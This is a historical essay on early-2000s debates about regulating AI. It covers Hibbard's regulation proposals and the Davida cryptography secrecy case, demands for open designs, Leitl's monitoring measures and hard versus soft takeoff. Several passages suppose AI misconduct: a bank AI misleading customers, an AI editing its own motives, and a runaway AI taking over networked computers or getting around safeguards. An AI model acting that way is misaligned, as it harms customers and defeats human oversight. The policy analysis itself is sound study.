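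The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) describes the case in detail. A National Science Foundation grant had helped fund Davida's research, and the university's patent foundation filed the application that October. On 21 April 1978 the Patent Office sent a secrecy order to Davida, the foundation and a graduate student at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Anyone who disclosed the invention risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order gave no reason, no end date and no method of appeal.

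Davida first heard about the secrecy order by telephone, while several students waiting in his office overheard. His department had been sending his technical report to almost anyone who asked, and he now had to name the people who had received it. The university's chancellor wrote to the head of the National Science Foundation for help. Before an answer came, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* printed the story, *The New York Times* picked it up, and within days it had spread across the country. On 15 June Davida received a single paragraph headed "Rescinding Order", which ended the secrecy after just under eight weeks.

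The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later called the order a bureaucratic error. The material had already appeared in the open literature, so the government could not classify it, and a middle manager had made the decision without higher review. After the publicity, Inman set up a review committee, which found the order unwarranted.

Hibbard was right about the threat of prison but wrong that the government took over Davida's work. It silenced Davida for a while and then gave up. The government's power was also narrower than Hibbard implied. The Invention Secrecy Act covered only patent applicants, and Inman said he knew of no limit on publishing such research inside the United States. Hibbard conceded in 2005 that many publications on cryptography had followed and that the government had more or less stopped trying to suppress them.

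He could have chosen better examples. At about the same time, the NSA had the Patent Office impose a secrecy order on the inventors of a cheap device for scrambling telephone and radio conversations. Inman said he had authorised the order after his reviewers disagreed, on the principle that doubtful cases should be decided in favour of national security. The order lasted until October 1978. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the government much more power, making information about atomic energy secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private researcher with no government money. Inman told the journal *Science* that his agency would like similar authority over cryptography. A government that regarded AI as another atomic bomb could have used the Act as a model.

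The later history of cryptography research bears on whether an agency could supervise AI research at all. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a nine-member group to find a compromise on cryptography. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the resulting voluntary arrangement, in which authors sent papers to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. Davida was the only member to dissent, partly because he feared a voluntary system would become compulsory. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two. Both cases were settled to the satisfaction of everyone involved. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper with a radical breakthrough might slip through.

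Wallerstein warned against assuming that this would work elsewhere. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the reviewing agency used and understood cryptography. If an AI regulator needs the same kind of expertise, the obvious place in government to find it may be the Department of Defense, but Hibbard, who in 2005 called the department the largest funder of AI research, would not have wanted to leave regulation to it.

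The Davida case better fits another part of Hibbard's argument, his hope that public pressure would influence the owners of AI. It worked roughly that way in 1978, when newspaper readers learned what an agency was doing and the agency backed down without a court ruling on the order. But that pressure freed a researcher from official control, while Hibbard wanted public pressure to increase official control.

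### The undefined terms

Hibbard's second objection was to the wording of the Institute's *Guidelines on Friendly AI*, a short list of design recommendations that accompanied the longer book. Several of them concern how an AI should learn its supergoal, the top goal from which it derives the others. Hibbard picked out words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" from four of the recommendations. He looked for rigorous definitions in the guidelines and in the longer texts behind them but found none, so the programmers, or the AI itself, would have to decide what the words meant.

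Suppose a bank builds an AI to manage savings, and the AI discovers that it can earn more by misleading customers who don't read their statements. Under the Institute's scheme, the AI should correct a goal that rests on a mistake, but the bank's programmers have told it that maximising fees is good. Whether that goal is mistaken depends on what "good" means, which the bank's own employees decide. The bank could therefore follow all of the Institute's recommendations and still have an AI that cheats its customers.

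His third objection extends this to the AI's early development. *Creating Friendly AI* defined friendliness partly through layers of the human mind: roughly, what all people share, the traits in which they vary around an average, and what is unique to each person. To apply this definition, an AI would have to understand most of humanity in great detail, which Hibbard thought would require superintelligence. Until it reached that level, it would need other values to guide its learning, and the Institute left these to the programmers as well.

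Yudkowsky conceded most of this. He wrote that the theory was "confessedly incomplete" and agreed that it was alarming not to have the full specification. A finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information reaching the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform, and it would have to specify how to teach the AI. In the meantime, he did not think a young AI should meddle in the world at all. If it had to, it might as well do what the programmer told it, perhaps with a veto of its own. Hibbard agreed that young AIs should have limited access to the world, but pointed out that an AI could hardly learn what humans have in common without meeting large numbers of them.

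Yudkowsky gave a different answer about the bank, or anyone like it. He had never meant the guidelines to force programmers to act against their will. He would be astonished if he could get people to understand the method even if they cooperated wholeheartedly, and he saw no chance of enforcing it on someone who opposed it.

Hibbard read the guidelines as if they were a draft law, but Yudkowsky had written them as advice for people who already wanted to build a Friendly AI. Advice can contain unfinished ideas because a sympathetic reader will try to work out what the author meant, whereas an unsympathetic company will interpret the gaps in its own favour. The objection is therefore somewhat unfair to the document, though it is fair to a policy with no other protection, and the Institute offered none against builders who did not want its advice. In 2005 Hibbard acknowledged that the newer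 theory of collective volition no longer relied on the undefined words.

Hibbard thought the Institute was vague because it was trying to control how an AI reflects on its goals, which he considered the wrong approach to safety. He wanted to give the machine fixed values to learn to satisfy, based on simple measures of human happiness, and to require only that its learning and reasoning be accurate. The people who taught a young AI would need to be well adjusted. He wanted the public to monitor them and the authorities to screen them like people who control major weapons. The Institute's plan did not include outside monitoring or screening of these teachers.

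### Prohibition, no regulation, or regulation

By 26 May the discussion had split into so many threads that Hibbard gathered his answers into one long message organized around the three possible government policies.

Hibbard rejected prohibition for practical reasons. He argued that politicians would never find the right moment to stop a technology that kept creating wealth, and that only a worldwide halt to technological progress could prevent outlaws from building AIs.

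Hibbard thought that leaving AI unregulated was almost certain to be unsafe, and would also be politically impossible if people had time to react. Films and novels had prepared the public to fear intelligent machines. Once such machines began to surprise people, he argued, politicians would intervene as they do with nuclear power, and would either ban the machines or regulate them. This argument is slightly at odds with his call for a movement, because if public alarm is bound to produce a law, the movement is needed mainly to make sure that the law is a good one.

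Hibbard wrote that real machine intelligence was decades away and that regulating the experiments of 2003 would be counterproductive, so he was not asking officials to inspect the Institute that year. Even if he was wrong about the date, he said, regulation need not interfere with research until some project achieved a breakthrough. In 2005 he set the threshold for regulation at human intelligence and added public research money and international treaties to his proposal.

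One objection Hibbard answered was that regulation would slow down the projects that obeyed it and let an unsafe one win. He replied that an outlaw project would suffer more, because it would have to hide its large computers, network use and clever staff, while law-abiding projects would have the resources of major corporations and government agencies. He added that the US government might even start its own Manhattan Project for safe AI. For scale, he noted that the federal budget was about $2.3 trillion and world spending on information technology about $3 trillion. His answer depends on dangerous AI needing conspicuous hardware, which he believed it would and Yudkowsky did not. It also gives a government control of the safe AI, although his critique had warned that governments would build AIs for political and military power.

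Hibbard called countries without regulation "a disturbing problem". He hoped that non-democracies were gradually disappearing and that richer democracies would reach a safe singularity first. More than twenty years later, non-democracies still exist, and his proposal for treaties now looks like the more useful part of his answer.

Others objected that regulators could never follow a superintelligence's thoughts, or that AIs would have to stay simple enough for officials to understand. Hibbard agreed that nobody could trace such thoughts in detail, but he expected an AI to pursue its values, so regulators could concentrate on those. Once safe AIs existed, he would trust them to design more intelligent ones and to check each other's work, so human officials would only have to be right about the first machines. Yudkowsky also expected a successful AI to take over keeping itself safe, but he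 and Hibbard disagreed about who should approve the first one.

Hibbard admitted that regulation could not guarantee safe AI, but argued that the risk was greater without it. He put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1.0. If that is correct, almost any law with some chance of working is worth trying. He gave no calculation for the figure, though, and his argument is much weaker if the true probability is lower. Someone who thought a careful private project had an even chance of success would want to know how much a law would reduce that chance before agreeing to it.

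### The objection he did not quote

In his critique Hibbard quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that Congress would adopt unworkable rules and his claim that the leading projects would have the brightest researchers, both from the Institute's passage on regulation. Both sentences are about who is competent, and Hibbard had a reasonable reply. On 26 May he wrote that government employees included very clever people, such as those who had worked on the Manhattan Project, and that it was ignorant prejudice to think all government employees stupid.

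Hibbard did not quote Yudkowsky's argument that a court could not objectively check compliance, a difficulty that even a clever official would face. He came closest to answering it when he said that the burden would be on designers to satisfy the regulators, as with any dangerous technology. This would help, since a company that had to prove its case could no longer simply keep quiet, but the regulators would still have to know what counts as proof. Hibbard's example was nuclear energy, where inspectors can rely on well-understood physics. Neither he nor Yudkowsky thought anyone yet had a comparable theory of intelligence.

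The undefined terms Hibbard complained about make the problem worse for any law based on the Institute's theory. If he could not find definitions of "valid" and "good" in three documents, a judge could not enforce them. To answer Yudkowsky, he needed a standard that an inspector could apply without relying on such words. He believed the values that an AI learns to satisfy could provide one, because designers have to specify them before the machine can learn anything.

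## Other critics who asked for openness and oversight

Other people besides Hibbard had objected since 2000 to the Institute deciding alone when its AI was safe. Most of these complaints appeared on the Extropians list, where enthusiasts for nanotechnology, life extension and AI debated. Some critics asked only to see the Institute's work and wanted no law. Eugen Leitl, who also posted as Eugene, and the sociologist James Hughes wanted governments to act. Hibbard eventually asked for public designs as well as regulation.

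### Requests to see the work

In September 2000, Samantha Atkins, a software developer, asked Yudkowsky by what right the Institute would keep its technology private when other people could use it well. She also asked why a small group of very bright people thought they would notice every problem without "the eyeballs of other nerds". She considered this more arrogant than trying to build a superhuman mind.

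Yudkowsky had once planned to make the AI open source, so that anyone could read, copy and change its code. In his reply to Atkins in *Earthweb from transadmin*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained that he had moved away from this plan after thinking about what half-finished versions might do to the economy. If people had to live with the results for fifty years, he wrote, he would publish anyway and let humanity adjust, but he expected the singularity to come soon enough to avoid the problem. He added that he had not yet seen anyone extend his published design ideas to a new area.

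Atkins had asked about checking designs as well as sharing them, but the reply did not address checking. A reader who can't extend a design may still notice a mistake in it.

Adrian Tymes thought that publishing would help the Institute finish its project. *Making HAL Your Pal* (Arctic Fox, 2001) quotes at length an April 2001 message in which he told Yudkowsky that one person working alone never completes a complex system. He wanted the Institute to publish notes detailed enough for a stranger to build from, because writing them would show Yudkowsky what was missing. For example, Tymes had once posted a calculator for plasma engines and only then noticed that its calculations were wrong. As far as he knew, no one else had found the error, so his example is better evidence for the value of writing things down than for the value of having readers.

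That July a list member who called himself Reason asked why the Institute had no project on SourceForge, a website where volunteers developed software together. In *question for the singularity institute people*, Yudkowsky (2001) said that the Institute might open the development of its tools, but that the AI itself was the wrong kind of program for this. He argued that volunteers do best when they are copying something people already understand, as the makers of Linux copied Unix. They also need an early version that does something impressive, and a general AI might need a great deal of code before it did anything at all. He also thought the early work required a very close team. Yudkowsky (2001) added later that day that part-time volunteers might still write isolated pieces for what he called a "closed-source project".

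These are sensible reasons not to let hundreds of strangers write the program, but a close team can refuse all outside contributions and still publish everything it writes. To justify keeping the code private, Yudkowsky needed an argument about harm, like the one he had given Atkins.

Rafal Smigrodzki, another regular on the list, suggested "extreme transparency" in November 2002. He wanted the Institute to show its coding and testing live on the internet, with weekly summaries for people who couldn't follow the technical details. Since the Institute was not after patents or profits, he saw no commercial reason for confidentiality. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, supported him for a different reason (Sandberg 2002). He thought many people would worry if Yudkowsky convinced them that his AI could work. Judging from experience with genetics, he thought people tend to accept a technology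 developed in the open. He did not expect openness to win over anyone who already found the whole project sinister, but he thought it might reassure people in the middle.

Under the two men's proposal, a worried reader could learn of a dangerous experiment in advance and complain about it. The Institute could still go ahead, because neither man asked for a power to stop the project.

Sandberg also wanted Yudkowsky to publish in academic journals, where critics might improve his ideas. Yudkowsky (2002), in *The nature of academia*, replied that he only needed enough people to understand the theory to help build the AI. He would care if somebody found a genuine bug, but he did not need to convince a majority of the field, and he would not spend his life writing papers to win "one last triumph on a battleground that's about to become obsolete". He had written one long paper, *Levels of Organization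 in General Intelligence*, partly because he felt he owed something to science. Sandberg (2002) answered that they disagreed because they had different views of how hard a seed AI would be to make. If a small skilled group can make one soon, months spent persuading professors are a serious loss. If it takes decades and many kinds of expertise, a group that stays outside the field will probably lack that expertise and overlook its own mistakes.

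### Leitl's ban

Leitl, who asked Yudkowsky to wait in 2001, had gone further than any of these people the year before. In the autumn of 2000, Brian Atkins, the Institute's director, told him that the world had no "Turing Police", the agency that keeps AIs from growing too powerful in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. Leitl answered, "Perhaps there should be one." He admitted that he was bad at politics and did not expect the danger for two or three decades, and said the logic of the debate had driven him to a position he would never have dreamed of holding before. In *Pointless Re*, Atkins (2000) told him that the Institute should be the least of his worries, since it had no plans to breed programs by evolutionary methods.

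The argument resumed in June 2002, when Leitl (2002) wrote in *fluffy funny or hungry beaver?* that experiments with self-improving AI could kill people, who think slowly and depend on a fragile natural environment. He wanted to reduce the rate of the most dangerous experiments and meanwhile make people less vulnerable. Leitl (2002) said he liked AI in general "just fine" but objected to a superhuman AI improving itself while humans could only watch.

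Leitl also accused the Institute of planning to have a very small group write down what it took to be the moral consensus and then impose it through a despotic machine. Yudkowsky (2002) called this a misrepresentation. He wrote that when humanity's whole future is at stake, any personal influence by the programmers is "undue influence", and that avoiding it was one of the deep questions his theory dealt with. Leitl told him that no human was fit to make decisions on this scale: "I don't trust anybody's judgement on this." Yudkowsky said that he didn't either, and that this was why the AI had to be more than a proxy for its programmers. On 9 June Leitl (2002) clarified that he did not trust Yudkowsky, or any other human, to build such an AI at all, whether it was Friendly or not.

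He wanted a ban on research into AI that could improve itself out of control. During the ban, other researchers would develop uploading, the copying of human minds into computers, so that people could think as fast as machines and meet a runaway AI "as meaningful players".

A ban also requires somebody's judgement, but Leitl saw some safety in the fact that the people enforcing it would not be omnipotent and their consensus could change. He called absolute control "intrinsically evil", however good the rules were. Yudkowsky replied that it makes no moral difference whether a rule comes from a group or an individual, because either you can work out what morality is made of or you can't. He also said that a Friendly AI would learn how people improve their morality, rather than permanently adopt the answers they had at the time. This would meet Leitl's worry if the AI worked as planned, but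 if it didn't, nobody could repeal it the way a legislature can repeal a bad ban.

Leitl's alternative could also have harmed people. Yudkowsky reminded him of his earlier statement that people who refused to upload would be "dogfood". Leitl corrected the word to "godfood", agreed that this was a possible outcome, and said that at least they would have made an informed choice. Many people would find that outcome hardly more acceptable than a decision by the Institute.

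The more practical dispute was about enforcement. Leitl called it a separate issue to address in due time, while Yudkowsky (2002) called it "the crux of the entire issue". He argued that attempts to slow AI down would stop nonprofits and universities before companies, companies before armies, and liberal democracies before rogue states. He also thought the plan had its technologies in the wrong order, because by the time there was enough computing power to upload millions of people, somebody would have built an AI with spare computers in a basement. Michael Roy Ames (2002) similarly thought it totally impractical to slow such experiments when there were millions of computers around the world.

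Smigrodzki liked Leitl's idea better than Yudkowsky's but feared that Yudkowsky was right, so he asked how many policemen and soldiers it would take, and what kind of laws. Leitl (2002), in *Fluffy bunnies and the FAI*, gave a short list:

- making vendors liable for insecure computer systems, and breaking up monopolies, so that a runaway AI would find fewer machines to take over;
- monitoring network traffic and building the means to cut off parts of the network;
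- tracking published research, hardware purchases and competent AI researchers;
- strict containment for dangerous experiments.

Leitl wrote that these measures guaranteed nothing but would reduce the risk with tolerable side effects. He thought it wildly optimistic to think a loner could collect enough hardware without leaving traces. Smigrodzki objected that most AI researchers meant to work on their own machines, so measures aimed at the network would only slow an AI's spread after it was too late. Leitl (2002) replied that he didn't listen much to what AI researchers said. In the same message he accepted, with an "alas", that the state would have to do the enforcing.

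Leitl produced this list eleven months before Hibbard answered Yudkowsky's challenge to write a rule. It avoids some problems with Hibbard's case, because an official can count computers without deciding whether a machine's goals are "valid" or "good". It also partly answers Yudkowsky's point about who would suffer first, since officials would notice companies buying large amounts of hardware long before they noticed a tiny nonprofit. An army could still exempt itself, though. Tracking every competent AI researcher is also a severe measure against people who have done nothing wrong, and Leitl did not discuss how it would affect them.

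### Goertzel and public consent

Ben Goertzel was designing his own AI, Novamente, so he had to consider what he would do if most people didn't want it. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) used "transcension" for any fundamental change that technology brings to life and mind, whether fast or slow. In a section on practical politics, he argued that such a change is more likely to succeed if more people accept it, and that a builder should therefore look for a version that is nearly as good by his own standards but much easier for the public to accept. For example, the builder might make every effort to let people go on living on Earth as they do now.

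Goertzel did not expect this to satisfy everyone. He wrote that the American government had banned hallucinogens and many kinds of stem cell research, and that people needed its approval to put chips in their own brains. He thought it naive to expect no opposition. He also doubted that anyone could guarantee what would happen after a transcension, or even promise that people could keep their old lives. That left a builder with three choices: lie and give the guarantee anyway, try to persuade people that the risk was worth taking, or launch the AI against most people's will.

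Goertzel chose persuasion because his own ethics valued choice. He was optimistic that it would work, since people have eventually accepted nearly every technology. But the plan at the end of his essay does not include a vote. Researchers would experiment with simple AIs, tell the world their findings, and educate as many people as possible. If the dangers then seemed acceptable, they would build advanced AI as fast as they could. Goertzel did not say who had to find the dangers acceptable, or what the researchers should do if the public listened carefully and still said no.

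Goertzel was just as ambivalent about small groups. He thought one could create a general AI that changed the world even if most people disliked the idea. If self-improving AI turned out to be too dangerous, he was willing to consider an AI guardian, slightly smarter than humans, that would watch everybody and prevent anyone from building dangerous technology. He thought a well-meaning small group might create it, perhaps within the United Nations or a national government, but that a power bloc pursuing its own interests was more likely to do so. He mentioned that Hibbard advocated deciding by American-style democracy, but was not sure this was the best approach. He also opposed letting one person or a "tiny research team" decide, and left the question of who should decide instead for another essay.

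Goertzel thought builders had a moral duty to seek the public's consent, but he left them to carry it out themselves. He therefore differed from both the critics who wanted legal regulation and those who wanted open code.

### The Singularity Summits

By 2006 the dispute had moved from the mailing lists to a public event, the Singularity Summit at Stanford, which was free and held on Saturday 13 May. Yudkowsky (2006) passed on the announcement in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. It named a Stanford undergraduate programme as host and the Institute as one of several co-sponsors. The Institute's executive director, Tyler Emerson, was to moderate with the investor Peter Thiel. The speakers included Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Bill McKibben, who was to appear from Maine as a life-size three-dimensional image.

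On the Wednesday before the summit, Hibbard (2006) complained in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that, judging by the speakers' statements on the event's website, nobody on the programme would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. McKibben wanted to prohibit the new technologies. Kurzweil favoured regulating biotechnology and nanotechnology but doubted that regulation would work for AI. Hibbard hoped that Bostrom might raise the subject, though he knew of nothing Bostrom had written in favour of it. He thought the obvious speaker was James Hughes, who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, and he also suggested the Dalai Lama, for ethical leadership.

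The complaint was fair, because the organisers had included a man who wanted a ban and several who wanted to go ahead, but no one who held a position between them. However, it came three days before the event, when adding a speaker would have been difficult. Jeff Medina suggested that Hibbard submit questions instead, and Hibbard sent two messages that afternoon. In one, he asked Yudkowsky whether the Institute meant to act before governments could. In the other, *two questions for Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2006) addressed Kurzweil's claim that a greater intelligence will always get around the safeguards of a lesser one. He asked whether designers could avoid this by building an AI that valued human happiness and so had no motive to get around the safeguards.

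Hughes replied to the complaint within an hour. He proposed another possible speaker, Gary Marchant of Arizona State University, who had written about whether global regulation of genetics and nanotechnology could work. Hughes (2006) also gave a reason for regulation that might appeal to people who disliked it. He expected calls for "complete prohibition", and thought supporters of AI should first propose moderate rules against hostile uses and runaway AI so that they would still be allowed to continue. Hibbard had predicted much the same choice between a ban and regulation. Hughes turned that prediction into tactical advice, but did not yet say what the moderate rules would be.

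Hughes (2007) said more in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, his talk at the Institute's second Summit that September. He called Friendly AI a good project but didn't think it was enough, because an AI's motives could drift or the AI could edit them. He compared people who worry about AI with people who worry about nuclear war, and said the sensible people in the nuclear case work on arms control, diplomacy and international policing. He thought it was magical thinking to hope that "three guys in their shorts" in a computer lab would solve all the world's problems.

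Hughes wanted governments and security firms to extend the networks that already tracked computer viruses, so that they could detect and counter machine minds that arose by accident or that somebody released. His example was the Storm Worm, malicious software that had reportedly taken over up to two million computers and attacked researchers who repeatedly tried to download it for study. He also pointed to the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, under which about 40 countries restricted trade in certain weapons and technologies, including some software and supercomputers. He wanted people who understood AI to talk to the officials behind such agreements. He imagined an international AI programme that would pay for ethical and social studies, as the Human Genome Project had done with 5% of its money. He said the American nanotechnology programme had done the same, although the House committee had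 voted down a fixed 5% share in 2003.

The monitoring network would do little about the Institute, because an AI that three people build on their own computers does not look like a virus until it leaves the lab. A correspondent whose comments appear in *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy, Using Democracy to Ensure Technology Benefits Us* (2007) found it much more plausible that people would build advanced AI on purpose than that it would evolve from computer viruses, as Hughes expected. Hughes himself thought the network police would probably need powerful AI of their own, and he wasn't sure they could control it any better than a soldier controls an elephant on a battlefield.

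His idea of licences applies more directly to a private lab. People need a licence to drive a car, so he thought they should need one for an equally dangerous AI system. He suggested that perhaps only governments should own superintelligences above a certain level, since only governments should own nuclear weapons, and that some technology might have to be banned. In his abstract he wrote that democratic governments, accountable to their citizens, should control the AI equivalents of bombs. Unlike Hibbard, who wanted the law to bind only the builders, he also wanted the machines themselves to hold licences. A mind that could understand and obey the obligations of a democracy would have the right to vote and own property, and would need a licence for its more dangerous abilities.

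Hughes did not say how an examiner would measure an AI's level, and he offered government ownership only as an idea for later discussion. He made the proposal at the Institute's own event, even though such a law would have made the Institute's central project illegal.

### "Open Source AI"

Hibbard combined the demands for openness and for law in a short workshop paper, *Open Source AI*. The paper is undated, but his *The Reductionist Apocalypse* gives the year as 2008. He started from the idea of an agent, someone who makes decisions on behalf of other people, as a politician does for voters. Agents are tempted to serve themselves, and the people they represent can prevent this only if they know what the agents are doing. Hibbard argued that the designers of superhuman AI, and the people who pay for it, are agents of all humanity, whether they like it or not. He wanted the law to recognise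 this and to require them to publish their designs. Sandberg had recommended openness as a way to earn trust, whereas Hibbard saw it as a duty that the designers owed to everyone else.

Hibbard also thought that outsiders would find mistakes. The Institute's plan depended on proving that an AI would stay friendly as it changed itself. Shane Legg had produced a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world, and Yudkowsky had replied that he only wanted to prove something about the AI's intentions. Hibbard answered that the same limit applies to intentions, because they also exist in a physical machine. That answer is too hasty, since engineers prove things about programs on the assumption that the hardware works, and such proofs can still be useful. Hibbard's better argument did not depend on Legg's proof. Even if a proof of friendliness is possible, mathematicians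 often make errors, which other mathematicians find after publication. Somebody also has to check that the AI in the laboratory matches the one in the proof. The Institute had named no outside body to check its promised proof, but anyone competent could do so if the design were public.

Careless or malicious people could copy a published design. Hibbard answered that good and competent people should build AI faster, and that their AIs should then stop the bad ones. He expected AI to appear first in a liberal democracy and to improve gradually. He thought it might need years or decades of learning after reaching the human level before its intelligence exploded. That delay would give democratic governments time to use their greater resources and win the race, even if everyone started from the same design.

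Hibbard considered and rejected the comparison with nuclear and biological weapons, whose details governments keep secret. He argued that those weapons only kill and destroy, so even a selfish elite has good reasons not to use them. Such an elite could use AI to gain power without destroying anything it valued, and to prevent anyone else from building their own. This is a strong argument against leaving AI in the hands of a few unaccountable people, but it does not make publishing the design safe. Publication lets more groups compete, and if the first group to succeed can shut out everyone else, it matters a great deal which group that is. Hibbard was relying on governments to outspend the other groups and to have years to do it.

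His direct evidence that openness works came from his own software, Vis5D, which he released in 1989 and described as the first open-source system for three-dimensional visualisation. The fears he had before the release never came true, and its users were generous and helpful. He admitted that this evidence was anecdotal. It is also a weak test of openness, because someone with bad motives can do very little harm with visualisation software.

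Hibbard acknowledged that the Institute was changing. Goertzel had become its director of research in early 2007, and under him it was sponsoring an open-source AI project called OpenCog. But complaints about secrecy continued. In a 2011 discussion, *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, a commenter wrote that Yudkowsky was reluctant to release work he thought relevant to building general AI.

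The blogger Scott Alexander later made a sharper case against open designs in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a Dr. Good, whose team discovers how to build a superintelligence but holds off until it can do the safety work. If the team publishes its findings, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on a machine at once, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon a superintelligence is running. Hibbard (2016) replied in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the first human-level AI would require computing resources on a large scale. He hoped public opinion would be overwhelmingly against secret, large-scale projects. If he was right about the computers, Dr. Amoral could read the plans but couldn't use them, at least until the necessary hardware became cheap.

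A project can also publish some things and keep others private. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, treated openness about source code, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as different policies. He thought more openness would mostly do good in the short term but have complex later effects. Since 2001, the Institute had published its theory of safety and kept the AI itself private. This policy gave Dr. Amoral less to download, but it would also have kept Samantha Atkins from checking the code for mistakes.

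## Two models of how AI would arrive

Hibbard's arguments for regulation and for open designs both assumed that governments would have time to act after the first intelligent machines appeared. Yudkowsky noticed this in his reply of 10 May 2003, writing that the proposals seemed to come from "an extremely different model of AI". He listed six assumptions he found in that model and said he disagreed with all of them. Hibbard answered them in order the next day.

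1. AIs are powerful tools that amplify the short-term goals of their users. Hibbard objected that he had never said "short-term", because understanding the long-term effects of one's behaviour is a key property of intelligence.
2. An AI's power is proportional to the computing resources behind it, and everyone works from much the same theory. Hibbard largely accepted this. He added that efficient algorithms matter too, and that powerful organisations would get hold of the essential ones.
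3. No AI rapidly improves itself, and there is no "first" AI. AIs enter society a bit at a time, as everybody's technology improves at about the same rate. Hibbard asked where this had come from, and said his book discussed how to train young AIs and how AIs would evolve.
4. Machine morality is an easy problem, so anyone can make an AI that does anything. Hibbard replied that he had never called building safe AI easy.
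5. Government workers can look at a design and tell whether the AI is safe. Hibbard answered that people expect officials to do this for nuclear power, and that he had not claimed it would be simple.
6. The public and the builders want different values in an AI, officials can understand the difference, and getting the public's values is worth more than any competence that society gives up by overruling the builders. Hibbard said that some organisations would certainly want AIs that maximised profits or won wars.

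Hibbard had good grounds for rejecting two of these descriptions. His critique did not limit AIs to short-term goals, and he had not called machine morality easy, although he did think it should start with a few simple values that the machine would elaborate as it learned. The two men were also closer on computing resources than the list suggests. Yudkowsky agreed in the same message that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because people with "truly insane amounts of computing power" might produce an AI without understanding it.

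Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether officials could regulate AI. Hibbard pointed out that Americans, doubting the safety of nuclear power, had democratically decided to stop building new plants. This is evidence that voters can refuse a technology, which takes no special knowledge. Yudkowsky doubted whether an official could tell from a mind's design what it would do.

They also disagreed about whether there was anything to vote on. Suppose, for illustration, that a private team's AI would give the public 80% of what it wants and has a 60% chance of working. A supervised team aims for 100%, but it has lost its best people and has only a 30% chance. The public does better on average with the private team, even though their interests conflict. Hibbard's examples of profit and war are good evidence that such conflicts exist. His only answer to the problem of losing the best people,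 given later that month, was that other, equally clever designers would cooperate with the regulators.

### Hard and soft takeoff

The assumption about self-improvement took longer to sort out. On 14 May Durant Schoon, another member of the list, asked Hibbard to consider the worst case, in which people cannot control an AI's rapid ascent. At that point, Schoon wrote, "No regulatory guidelines will be able to help us." Hibbard quoted the passage in his reply two days later but answered only its footnote, which was about happiness, and returned to the older disagreement over whether to fear errors in an AI's goals or the intentions of powerful people.

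That disagreement is connected with the one about speed. If an AI takes ten years to surpass its owners, their intentions matter a great deal, because they have all that time to use it for their own purposes. If it takes a weekend, they will hardly have time to misuse it, and the outcome depends on whatever mistakes they have already made.

On 23 May, Goertzel explicitly linked the type of takeoff to regulation, in a message that Hibbard quoted in his reply three days later. He associated a hard takeoff with a radical insight in AI design and a favourable run of self-improvement in one system. A soft takeoff, he wrote, offers "many obvious possibilities for safeguarding" that a hard one does not. Goertzel thought Hibbard was exploring those possibilities, while much of what the Institute said applied better to a hard takeoff. He himself guessed that the takeoff would be "semi-hard", which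 he did not find very reassuring.

Hibbard agreed that timing mattered and finally gave his forecast. He expected intelligence to eventually increase very quickly to very high levels, and wrote that an unsafe AI might be "the seed for the singularity". So Yudkowsky had been wrong to think Hibbard's model had no room for a seed AI or a rapid rise. But Hibbard thought the first intelligent machines might be decades away, and he expected years or even decades to pass between their arrival and that rapid rise.

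He thought the first machines were far off because nobody was making progress on what he called the grounding problem. A machine cannot reason intelligently about horses unless it connects the word "horse" with the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses, and solving this would take much faster computers. After that, he expected more technical difficulties and a long period of learning. Human intelligence takes decades to mature, and higher animals generally take longer to grow up than lower ones, so a superintelligent machine might need a great deal of experience to use its abilities well.

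The comparison with animals is the forecast's weakest part, and Hibbard's own book gives a reason to doubt it. A machine that serves billions of customers can gather more experience of people in a day than a person does in a lifetime. Its owner can also copy what it has learned into another machine, which no parent can do with a child.

In *Milestones for GISAI*, a message to SL4 about the stages of building a seed AI, Yudkowsky (2001) defined hard takeoff without mentioning speed. He wrote that it has started once the AI is on a curve of self-improvement that needs no significant human input and does not stop until the AI is well past human intelligence. He thought this would probably start before the AI equalled a human, and that a careful designer should allow for an even earlier start. If so, Hibbard's 2005 proposal to begin regulating at human-level intelligence had a serious flaw, because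 the AI would already be improving without anyone's help by then.

Yudkowsky (2006) explained why AI might advance suddenly in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter whose draft is dated 31 August 2006. He compared AI with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. As long as each fission led on average to fewer than one other, the reaction died out. When the average reached 1.0006, the reaction's intensity doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky thought that self-improvement in AI might have a similar threshold. Progress would peter out if each improvement led to 0.9994 further ones, but would keep growing if it led to 1.0006. Researchers could therefore work slowly for years and then face a process that runs at the speed of transistors.

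Fermi could control his reactor only because some of the neutrons, fewer than one in a hundred, appeared late, by about ten seconds on average. Without these delayed neutrons, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of self-improving AI may likewise depend on the slowest step in the process, and in 2006 nobody knew what that step would be.

### What officials could do in the time available

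If the takeoff lasted only a few days, an inspector who visited monthly could miss all of it. A judge could issue an emergency order overnight, but someone would have to bring the case with evidence, and the builders would have to be still able to obey. Governments would not have time even to arrange a meeting to discuss a treaty. In the Davida case, the secrecy order came about six months after the patent application. Hibbard accepted this point on 26 May, writing that if the singularity came before the public and the government could react, there was no need to worry about regulation "because it will be too late".

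He conceded more than he had to. If a takeoff lasts only a few days, responding after it starts is useless, but officials can still act beforehand. An inspector could have visited the squash court at any time while the layers went up, and a law could have required Fermi to get permission before adding the last one. A treaty already in force could apply the same rules to other countries.

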